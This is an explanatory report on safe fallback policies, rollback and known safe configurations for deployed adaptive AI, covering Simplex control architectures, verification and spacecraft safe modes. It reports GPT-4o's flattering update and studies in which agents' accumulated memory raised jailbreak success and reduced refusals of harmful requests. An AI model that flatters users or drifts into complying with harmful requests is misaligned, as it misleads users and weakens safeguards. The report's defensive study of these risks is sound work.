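# Safe fallback policies and rollback paths for deployed adaptive AI

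## Fallback, rollback and the meaning of a known safe configuration

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release. Some systems learn during use, as when a recommendation model adjusts to what its users click. Others change because their developers update them. Either kind of change can go wrong, and the operator then needs a safe configuration to return to.

Engineers have two main ways to return a deployed AI system to safe operation. A fallback policy is the behaviour that takes over when operators can no longer trust the normal behaviour. A rollback replaces the current version of the system with an earlier one. Both require a known safe configuration, meaning a complete setting of the system for which somebody can give evidence of safety under stated conditions.

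### Two kinds of adaptation

When regulators write about adaptive systems, they mostly mean systems that learn while in use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and *Recital 12* explains adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that lets the system change while in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists "adaptive model" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as a synonym for a continual learning model, which has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data arrive. Its opposite is a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use.

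A locked model can still be part of an adaptive system, in the wider sense, if its maker replaces it every few weeks. In medicine, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive ones, Healthcare Dive reported. Medical AI has changed mainly through makers' updates, and even these fit poorly with the rules, because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

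In AI agents, the two kinds of adaptation are hard to separate. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, points out that an agent can adapt by storing and reusing its experience, without any change to the underlying model. A company may therefore run a system that learns in use even though it has never retrained the model.

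### Fallback, rollback and trigger

Fallback and rollback differ in speed and in what they change. A fallback is already loaded, so it can take over within milliseconds, which a vehicle or an aircraft may need. The faulty component often stays installed, and the fallback gives people time to find out what happened. A person can also take over from the computer. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes fallback to a manual mode among the actions that a contingency plan may contain.

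A rollback returns a system to normal operation by reinstalling an older version. It often takes hours, because people have to agree that the new version is at fault and then distribute the old one. A car drifting out of its lane cannot wait that long. A chatbot, however, may have no fallback behaviour that could do its job, so OpenAI responded to an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 by restoring the previous version.

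Rollback has a narrower meaning in some writing on agents. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it means returning one agent's run to an earlier checkpoint and carrying out compensating actions, such as cancelling an order, for steps already taken. This undoes part of one task without changing the version of the system.

A trigger is the rule, monitor or person that decides to start a fallback or a rollback. In the control systems that Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, the trigger is switching logic that hands control to a simpler controller whenever the machine is about to leave the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe. For updates to AI agents, Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*,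 asks that a trial release have an explicit condition for stopping and somebody with explicit authority to stop it. A late trigger allows harm, but every unnecessary switch from an early one reduces performance, and operators who see many of these switches may be tempted to loosen the trigger.

### What a configuration contains

People often speak of "the model" as though it were the whole system. Lonkar writes an agent's configuration as six components: the model, its prompts and policies, persistent memory, tools, the logic that coordinates them, and governance constraints. Ding and colleagues add records that few people would call memory, among them access credentials, lists of unfinished tasks, and the conditions under which an agent starts to act unprompted. For learning systems in general, a configuration contains at least:

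- **Weights**, the numbers that a model acquires in training.
- **The system prompt**, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user writes to it.
- **Stored memory**, including notes on past tasks, user preferences, and summaries made from either.
- **Tools and permissions**, meaning the programs that the system can call and the data and accounts that it can reach.
- **Thresholds**, the cut-offs at which the system acts, warns, or refers a case to a person.
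- **Data pipelines**, the code that collects, converts and delivers the inputs, and in a learning system the training examples too.

To see why the whole list matters, suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend insulin doses, and the system keeps notes on how each patient responded. In March the maker releases version 2 with new weights. Its engineers also change the pipeline to deliver blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. Because version 2 did well in tests, they raise the dose above which a pharmacist must sign, from 10 units to 20.

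In May, version 2 begins to recommend too much insulin, and the maker restores the weights of version 1. The pipeline still delivers glucose readings in millimoles per litre, so a reading of 180 mg/dL arrives as 10. Version 1 treats this as a dangerous low and recommends no insulin for a patient who needs it. The pharmacist still sees only doses above 20 units. The recommendations also still draw on notes from version 2's two months in use, and the latest of these record how patients responded to overdoses. The weights are the same as in February, but nobody has tested them with this combination of pipeline, review threshold and notes.

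Computer security had a demanding standard for restoring systems long before language models existed. In an older wording of a NIST control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces as *CP-10 Information System Recovery And Reconstitution*, returning to a "known secure state" means that the operator resets all parameters to secure values, reinstalls patches and software, re-establishes the settings, loads the most recent backup known to be secure, and then tests the whole system. A later wording, in a copy titled *CP-10 System Recovery and Reconstitution*, refers to restoring components to a "known, operational state" from protected records. This is a weaker standard than safety, because a system can be operational merely by running and giving answers, as version 1 in the hospital did in May.

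*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that rolling back an AI agent should also cover retrieval indices, learned skills, cached plans and outputs that the agent has already sent to other systems. The survey acknowledges that the experiments it cites motivate this requirement but do not prove it.

### Safe for which task, where, and on what evidence

No configuration is safe without qualification. NIST's control *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, as listed by Open Security Architecture, leaves each organisation to specify the state to which its system should fail, the failures and components covered, and the information to preserve. A claim that an AI configuration is safe needs the same kind of detail.

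A configuration is known to be safe only for a particular task. The insulin model may be safe for adults on a ward and unsafe for newborns. Even a mathematical proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In a small example from Maderbacher and colleagues, safety means that a quantity x always stays between −3 and 8, and a proof of this establishes nothing about anything else the machine does.

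Whether a configuration is safe also depends on its environment. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the vehicle or robot around it behaves correctly, or that it fails safely when conditions change. They add that formal verification of a neural network holds for specified inputs and under assumptions about the model. Conditions do change, often without notice. The FDA's glossary defines data drift as a shift in the inputs to a deployed model, which can result from new patient groups or new ways of collecting data. A version that was safe in January may therefore be unsafe in November, even though the version itself has not changed. This matters for rollback because an old version must run under present conditions.

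The last thing to specify is the evidence that a configuration is safe. Lonkar tested a statistical gate for updates in a simulation. The gate compares an automatic evaluator's scores with those of a more trusted procedure on a separate sample, and corrects for any optimism in the evaluator. When the sample was representative, the gate accepted no harmful update in any of nine conditions, each with 3,000 simulated campaigns. Lonkar then made the sample unrepresentative, so that the evaluator's optimism appeared to be 0.05 when it was really 0.25. The gate then accepted at least one harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. These numbers are synthetic and were chosen to make the effect visible, so they don't measure how often real samples are misleading, but they do show that a formal guarantee can fail completely when one of its assumptions is false.

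Learning in use makes all this harder because the running version is no longer the one that was tested. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They write an agent's output as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where x is the task, θ is the weights, and M(x) is the past experience the agent retrieves from memory for that task. Even with θ fixed, y can change as the memory M fills up.

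The researchers let agents build memory from harmless tasks only, and compared their responses to harmful requests before and after. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

Longer prompts alone might have caused the rise, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions. They think stored experience pushes an agent towards acting where it would otherwise have refused, because it consists of ways to get things done. When the agents kept learning during household tasks, no model returned to its initial level of safety.

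A coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) changed more sharply. After it accumulated memory, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and the size of the effect will vary between systems, but the direction is consistent enough to matter for rollback. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the weights were identical before and after, so restoring them would not have reversed the change.

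A known safe configuration for a learning system has to preserve both the model and the memory as they were when tested. For trial releases, Lonkar concludes that the candidate should not change itself during the trial, and that if it must, each resulting version counts as a new candidate or needs a separate justification. This keeps the test results applicable to the system in use, but gives up some of the learning that people wanted from it.

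### Five answers, and where they part

Laws and standards call for fallback measures but barely specify what configuration a system should return to. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". NIST's draft outline of January 2026 includes baseline configurations, change control and fail-safe procedures among its proposed controls for predictive models that operators update based on results. Individual fields have worked out what such plans should contain, and they have arrived at five different answers.

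In the Simplex architecture, control engineers keep a simple controller, whose safety they have verified, ready to take over from the learned one. Spacecraft and some medical devices drop to a reduced mode, such as a spacecraft's safe mode, which preserves the system until people have diagnosed the fault. AI laboratories restore the last version that worked. Regulators and learning theorists limit in advance how far a system may change, so that it stays close to something already tested. Developers of automated vehicles try to keep the vehicle running in a reduced mode long enough to reach a stable stop, because a car that halts in traffic creates a new danger.

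Real systems combine these methods. Lonkar's scheme restricts which updates are allowed, tries them on a small scale, and restores the earlier configuration if the trial fails. Zheng and colleagues back up a learned controller with a verified one and use tests to set the point at which the system switches. A hospital could do both and also keep a paper dosing chart.

The five answers part on three questions:

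1. **Detection.** Can the system, or anyone watching it, tell in time that it needs to revert? A monitor that compares a vehicle's position with a known boundary has an easier job than a team trying to notice that a chatbot has become slightly worse for some of its users.
2. **Reliability of the fallback.** Will the fallback work when called on? A standby component may sit idle for years, and a defect in it can stay hidden for as long.
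3. **Completeness of the restoration.** Does restoring the model also restore the memory, permissions and data around it? Ding and colleagues, who coded 435 works for their survey, call rollback the rarest capability in the life of an agent's stored state. Some effects lie beyond any rollback, since a restored configuration, as Lonkar notes, cannot reverse an irreversible action that the agent has already taken in the outside world.

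## The case for a simple verified controller behind the learner

A Simplex system has a high-performing controller, often a neural network, called the advanced controller, and a simple, verified backup called the baseline controller. A decision module monitors the state of the machine and switches between the two. The machine, which could be a robot, an aircraft or a power grid, is called the plant.

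This arrangement suits adaptive AI because engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof of safety. The proof covers only the baseline controller and the decision module, and assumes nothing about the advanced controller.

### Upgrading a machine while it runs

Simplex began as a way to update the software of factories and defence systems without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better way to run a process. The line manager refused to install it. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

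Engineers who needed high reliability usually ran copies of one program on several computers and used the output most of them agreed on. This makes upgrades either useless or dangerous, which Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Suppose three computers vote, and an engineer installs a better program on one of them. The other two outvote it, so the improvement has no effect. If the engineer upgrades two computers and the new program has a bug, the two computers running it outvote the third and the system fails.

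Sha and colleagues' solution was analytic redundancy, in which two components meet the same stated requirements but need not produce the same output. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive, though the cabin is much more comfortable. In a control system, the requirements include limits on the state of the plant. One computer leads while the others check that the plant stays within those limits. If a majority of them detect a violation, they replace the leader within two sampling periods of the slowest computer. This allows a single upgraded computer to improve performance, because the others accept commands that differ from their own as long as the plant stays within its limits.

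To replace one running unit of software with another, the system goes through four stages:

1. It creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. It gives the new unit live inputs and any stored state that the unit needs. The new unit starts computing, and the system monitors its output without using it.
3. It waits for that output to settle.
4. It turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's. It can then delete the old unit.

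When several units change together, the system waits for all of them to settle and then switches them all at once. If any switch fails, the system can automatically abandon the upgrade and return to the old units. Sha and colleagues describe this automatic return only for simultaneous upgrades, and it works only while the old units still exist. Once they are deleted, a separate safety unit, which holds the baseline controller, has to provide the protection.

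Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, but their changes could only improve the control, not degrade it. A version with three computers also withstood sabotage by somebody with full administrative rights on one of them. These were demonstrations without published measurements, and the inverted pendulum is one of the best-understood problems in control engineering. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

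### Why the fallback should be simple

Lui Sha's argument for a simple fallback appears in a set of course slides, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It assumes that complex software has more bugs, that the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and that every project has a limited budget. A formula consistent with these assumptions is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort that went into it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity therefore does as much damage as halving the effort.

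Let k, t and C all equal 1. A team with 10 units of effort could put it all into one version, write three versions that vote, or use half of it on a fallback with a tenth of the complexity.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One version, all the effort | e^(−1/10) | 0.905 |
| Three versions, a third of the effort each, majority vote | r = e^(−0.3) = 0.741, then 3r² − 2r³ | 0.833 |
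| Simple fallback, half the effort | e^(−0.1/5) | 0.980 |

Three versions do worse than one because each receives so little effort that voting cannot make up the difference. The simple fallback does best, keeping the system safe with a probability of at least 0.980 if the switch to it is perfect. The advanced version, built with the other half of the effort, has a reliability of 0.819. If the two fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 0.996.

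These figures depend heavily on the switch. If it catches only half of the advanced version's failures, the probability of staying safe falls to 0.908, hardly better than a single version with no fallback. The fallback must also be much simpler than the program it replaces. With half the complexity and half the effort, its reliability would be 0.905, the same as the single version's. The formula is based on assumptions about software, not failure records, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

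The slides also include an exercise about a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting program. Joe can certainly write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe should run quicksort on a copy of the list, check the result, and use bubble sort if the check fails. This guarantees at least a B, because checking whether a list is sorted is easy and the original list is still available if quicksort fails. A vehicle can't try again after hitting a wall, so its decision module has to act before the failure.

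### When the switch has to happen

How early the decision module must act depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) define it as a set that contains no unsafe state and that the plant cannot leave while the baseline controller is in charge. Before each command from the advanced controller takes effect, the decision module checks whether it could take the plant out of the set by the next time step. If so, the baseline controller takes over.

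Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. But switching at 10 m would be too late if the module decides only every 0.1 s and the advanced controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime. In 0.1 s the vehicle could cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. It would then need 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 m to stop. The module must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 11.4 m away. If it decided only every 0.5 s, it would have to switch at about 17.4 m.

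Engineers can work out the recoverable set for a braking vehicle with school physics. For other machines, they often look for a Lyapunov function, V(x), which assigns each state x a number that is zero at the desired resting point, positive elsewhere, and always falling while the baseline controller is in charge. The state then behaves like a ball that can only roll downhill inside a bowl, with V as its height, so it cannot get out over the rim. If V falls throughout the region where V ≤ c, and that region contains no unsafe state, the whole region is recoverable.

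For example, suppose that under the baseline controller a quantity x changes at the rate −x + x³, and that x is unsafe when |x| exceeds 0.8. Let V = x². Its rate of change is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. The controller can therefore bring x back to zero from anywhere in that range, but the safety limit restricts the usable region to V ≤ 0.64, where x lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If x starts outside the range from −1 to 1, it keeps moving away from zero. At x = 1.1, for instance, it grows at a rate of about 0.23.

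*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard method for systems that obey linear equations, ẋ = Ax. Engineers set V = xᵀPx and find P by solving AᵀP + PA = −Q, where Q is any positive-definite matrix. The region V ≤ c is then an ellipsoid. The true recoverable set of a nonlinear machine is seldom an ellipsoid, so a module that uses one will switch earlier than it has to.

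In return, the check is very fast. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a real pendulum with a neural network and used xᵀPx as an index of instability, switching controllers when it reached 1. Computing the index took less than half a microsecond. They did not predict the next state, which the safety guarantee strictly requires, because time was short and the ellipsoid of states treated as safe was already conservative. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments, but it means their safety case depends partly on testing.

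A barrier certificate can cover more of the recoverable set than an ellipsoid. It is a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero everywhere else. Under the baseline controller, h can fall only slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses into negative values. Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from a Lyapunov ellipsoid, use an algorithm to stretch it into other shapes, and then derive the switching rule from h. The decision module estimates h one step ahead with a Taylor polynomial, subtracts the largest possible error, and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any variable could cross its operating limit within one step.

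Damare and colleagues tried this on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The solar inverter's voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. To test the timing, they used a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the module switched after 127.4 time steps, and without it the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the margin was about 9 milliseconds. The neural network they trained for normal use brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the baseline controller. Switching much earlier than necessary would therefore lose some of that speed.

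A search of 100,000 starting states found five small disturbances that would make the network break the voltage limit. With Simplex in place, none of the five did. The decision module checks only where the next command would take the plant, so it works the same way whether the network fails because of an attack, a bad update or ordinary error.

### Handing control back to the learner

In the original Simplex designs, an advanced controller that made one unrecoverable move stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. That is reasonable for a factory upgrade, but a robot that follows this rule will spend the rest of its journey on the fallback after one such move. Returning control too soon can make the system switch back and forth between controllers, so the condition for returning control has to be stricter than the takeover condition no longer being met.

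Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the learned controller. The module can simulate the learned controller for several steps and hand back control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the plant is a set distance inside the boundary. Their simulated rover uses the distance rule. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the fallback takes over at an instability index of 1 and keeps control until the index is below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues' rover has a stricter rule, which requires a person to acknowledge each safety stop before the network can drive again.

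A learner that regains control without retraining may repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the baseline controller is in charge. The learner continues to propose commands, but they are not sent to the plant. Instead, a simulator computes what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set.

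The rover ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the baseline controller had to step in on 456 of the runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. In tests of the network on its own from 1,000 starting points, retraining cut the number of runs that reached a point where Simplex would have intervened from 100 to 8. It raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Even 3 million further samples of the original training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations that the rover actually met. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the result is only weak evidence of how the rover would manage on new ground.

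The change was even larger in a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained its controller, which then reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates, it never reached one in testing. The baseline controller only turns off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin already in the body.

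In another experiment, they trained neural networks to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, the baseline controller replaced each unrecoverable command and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner trained on its own bad command together with a large penalty. When they tested the networks without a fallback, those trained the first way made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, and those trained the second way never did. If a fallback corrects a learner's errors without penalizing them, the learner may never learn to avoid them, and its record in service will look much better than its actual skill.

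How long the fallback stays in control also affects what the network can learn. On the microgrid, Damare and colleagues retrained the network on the five disturbances it had failed to handle. With the quickest hand-back rule, the fallback ran for a total of 40 time steps, and the network remained vulnerable to some of the five. With slower rules, under which the fallback ran for 70 or 95 steps, the network withstood all five.

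### Checking the plan instead of proving the controller

Verifying the baseline controller is often the hardest part of Simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to do so. The architecture's decision module always stores a complete plan that it has already checked, such as a sequence of commands that steers a car to the roadside and stops it there.

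At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, the baseline controller adds further commands to complete the plan, and the module simulates the result. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the stored plan. The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow and stays safe even if both controllers are wrong.

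Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. Their baseline was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had mainly analysed for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft and no Simplex, two came within 175 feet of each other, and the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept three aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart and 15 aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less in a four-aircraft scenario that was safe either way. The networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and follow straighter paths.

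A margin of half a foot is acceptable only if the simulation is almost exact, but these tests used the same model for the simulated aircraft and the module's predictions. The module also has to decide every two seconds. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because they continue on the stored plan, but it takes control away from the advanced controller. Mehmood and colleagues in effect avoid a difficult proof, but their approach needs fast computers and an accurate model.

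### When the learner also does the seeing

So far, we have assumed that the decision module has access to the true state of the plant. In a self-driving car, however, neural networks often provide that information, and a module that relies on them to locate obstacles will not react to any obstacle they fail to detect.

One remedy is to give the safe side its own, simpler sensing. Nesti and colleagues' physical rover has a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but only the LiDAR feeds the safety monitor. The monitor and the neural network run in separate virtual machines on the same computer, so an attacker who takes over the network's side cannot reach the brakes. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safe side limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered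 a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two LiDAR readings. They acknowledge that the separation made the hardware and software considerably more complex, and in Sha's formula, greater complexity lowers reliability.

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a LiDAR method to detect obstacles. Its developers could calculate exactly how tall an obstacle must be for the method to detect it at a given distance, which gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The method cannot see lane markings, so the car also brakes for harmless objects beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, let the safe side also use the neural network's lane detection. They argue that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection or depend on it.

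In a driving simulator, each design was run ten times with a network made to miss a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time, and both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once, compared with seven times for Synergistic Simplex. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the safe side send its detection of the obstacle to the driving software before braking. The software then changed lanes early enough to finish 29 of 39 runs.

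These gains assume that obstacles do not move, sensors do not fail, and lane detection is correct. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. If each fault then has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection in the system, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a system failure probability of 0.5 with Perception Simplex, 0.625 with Synergistic Simplex, and 0.75 with no safety layer. A single neural network produced both the lane and the obstacle outputs in the simulator, so one fault could plausibly affect both.

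### What a proof costs, and what it covers

Computers now do much of the verification. Damare and colleagues' method derives both the barrier certificate and the switching rule automatically. In one version, a neural network proposes the certificate and a mathematical solver checks it. If the check fails, the solver returns a counterexample that helps train a better candidate. Nobody has to trust the network, because the solver verifies the final certificate. This certificate worked about as well as the one from the conventional method, triggering the switch about two time steps before a violation, compared with three for the conventional one.

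Jäger and colleagues used software to certify baseline controllers for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Each certification took about 100 minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough to try many controllers, and the team tried 24. They kept two that complement each other, a slow controller that can recover from a wider range of positions and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, using both let the advanced controller stray slightly further from the path before a switch than using either alone. The lengthy computation all happens before deployment, and each decision on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average. However, the proofs rely on a small model that describes the robot by its distance from the path and its heading error, and the certification method has not yet been shown to handle systems with many more variables.

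The same experiment shows that a proof's guarantee can fail badly when the real system differs from the model. Jäger and colleagues made the advanced controller steer the wrong way and let the decision module look one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs using the proof's equations, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path. With the same lookahead, the real robot's largest deviations ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the controllers and the curve. The equations had left out factors such as wheel slip and motor delays.

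Looking 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within 0.7 m, but the researchers found the 15-step figure by trial and error. With 10 steps, each of the two baseline controllers was safe by itself, but the pair broke the limit on two of the three curves. The safety of the working version therefore depends on both a proof and a margin found by testing. Easier proofs will not remove the need for that margin. A proof of the control law also does not show that the brakes still work on a fallback that has sat idle for a year.

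### Where the method stops working

Simplex needs a model that predicts what the plant will do next, a safety property that a computer can check, and a simple backup controller good enough to take over. The case for it is strong where all three are available, as they often are for robots, aircraft and power grids. A developer can then change the learned controller every day, or let it learn continuously, and keep the same safety guarantee.

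Even in physical systems, one of the three conditions may be only partly met. The artificial pancreas has a simple alternative, which is to stop delivering insulin, and a checkable property, which is that blood glucose must not fall too low. But the recoverable set in Phan and colleagues' study does not cover high glucose, which will harm a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for long enough. The fallback therefore protects only against low glucose, and is safe only for a limited time.

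Open-ended language tasks often lack all three. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, no equation predicts what a user will do after reading an answer. No program can reliably decide whether an answer is harmful, since that may depend on other illnesses the user has not mentioned. There is also no simple program that can answer the questions in the chatbot's place. An older model could, but it is about as complex as the new one and nobody has proved it safe. Refusing to answer is simple, but it does not help somebody who needs to know whether they have just taken an overdose.

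The method does suit some actions of language-model agents. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The account balance is easy to predict, a spending limit is easy to check, and the fallback can hold a payment until a person approves it. A small verified program could enforce the limit no matter how often the company replaced the model behind the agent. It would stop the agent from emptying the account, but it would still let through a forged invoice below the limit.

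## The case for shedding functions and waiting for people

A Simplex fallback continues the machine's main job, so engineers have to find a simple controller that can do it. In a reduced mode, the system gives up most of that job, runs only what it needs to stay intact and reachable, and waits for people to find out what went wrong. Because the mode does so little, engineers can use it to respond to many different faults, including some that nobody foresaw.

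### Safe mode on a spacecraft

Spacecraft need a reduced mode partly because they are far from Earth. Signals from Cassini, which orbited Saturn, took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close while Cassini's fuel tanks were being pressurized, the tanks could have reached a catastrophic pressure before the first sign of trouble arrived (Morgan, 2011, *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*).

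Morgan works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and runs many of NASA's planetary missions. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) lets a spacecraft respond to a fault by itself only if people on the ground can't practically do so or if the fault needs action within two weeks, and it always leaves the diagnosis to people.

Monitors on a spacecraft compare measurements, such as temperatures and voltages, with set thresholds. Many act only after a measurement breaks its limit enough times in a row, as Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. This stops a momentary spike from triggering a response. Where a false alarm would have serious consequences, JPL asks for two independent detections.

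Some spacecraft faults have a specific response, such as switching to a spare unit. Safe mode is the programmed precaution for conditions that don't, according to JPL's *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009), which reported on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's unexpected reboot that June. The reboot put the orbiter into safe mode for the sixth time in under three years.

A typical entry goes as follows:

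1. The computer cancels the list of stored commands that it was working through.
2. It turns off the science instruments and everything else that the spacecraft can survive without.
3. It turns the spacecraft so that the solar panels, if it has any, face the Sun and produce more power than the spacecraft uses. The new orientation must also keep temperatures stable.
4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries little data but works without precise pointing.
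5. It sends engineering data to Earth and waits for commands.

When these aims conflict, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second, and the ability to transmit third. Operators may still be able to repair a spacecraft that receives commands but cannot reply. The design rules collected in NASA's *Initialization* allow the signal to Earth to be intermittent as long as its timing is predictable.

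The safe state typically has to last two weeks without help, so that one missed radio contact does not become an emergency. Monitoring continues during this time, because an operator's mistake may have triggered the safe state and a real fault could still follow.

Two faults need their own responses. A severe power loss would shut down the computer that runs safe mode, so one response detects the falling voltage and disconnects non-essential equipment first. If no commands arrive for too long, a second response keeps trying to restore contact until a command gets through. Morgan notes that all responses except this one eventually disable themselves, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever.

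### Restarting with less and less stored information

Restarting a computer often clears a software fault, but not if the software reloads the bad data that caused it. NASA's rules therefore require each successive restart to rely on less information from before the fault. If the restarts keep failing, the software reaches a "fully known and tested initial configuration". Some missions have carried a separate minimal version of the flight software that can run without the file system.

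This approach treats everything the system has stored since launch as a possible cause of the fault, which for a learning system would include what it has learned. Engineers still need the stored information to diagnose the fault, so JPL requires a spacecraft to record data before, during and after a fault response, and to protect those records from being overwritten.

A spare part does not protect against a mistake in the design. Hogan (2009) explains in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, a guide for satellites near Earth, that a design or coding error affects every unit of the same type, so switching to a spare brings the error back. A harmful AI update is an error of this kind. A second copy of the updated model would not help, but a reduced mode that did not use the model might.

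### Coming back in stages

JPL does not let a spacecraft resume a cancelled command sequence by itself, except during critical events. People decide what to restart and in what order. The orbiter Mars Odyssey entered safe mode on 28 November 2009. By 3 December it was relaying messages again, starting with the rover Spirit's, and the team planned to restart science the next day, according to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Safe Standby* (2009).

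Recovery can take much longer. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter went into safe mode again in August 2009 and stayed there until 8 December. JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* (2009) reports that the team had uploaded new software the week before and would check every instrument before resuming science.

Operators still work this way. In November 2026, NASA teams were investigating separate faults on the Perseverance rover and the 25-year-old Odyssey orbiter (NASA, 2026). Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that both had stopped science work, Perseverance because of an antenna problem and Odyssey because of a problem with a wheel that helps to point it.

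### When stopping would lose the mission

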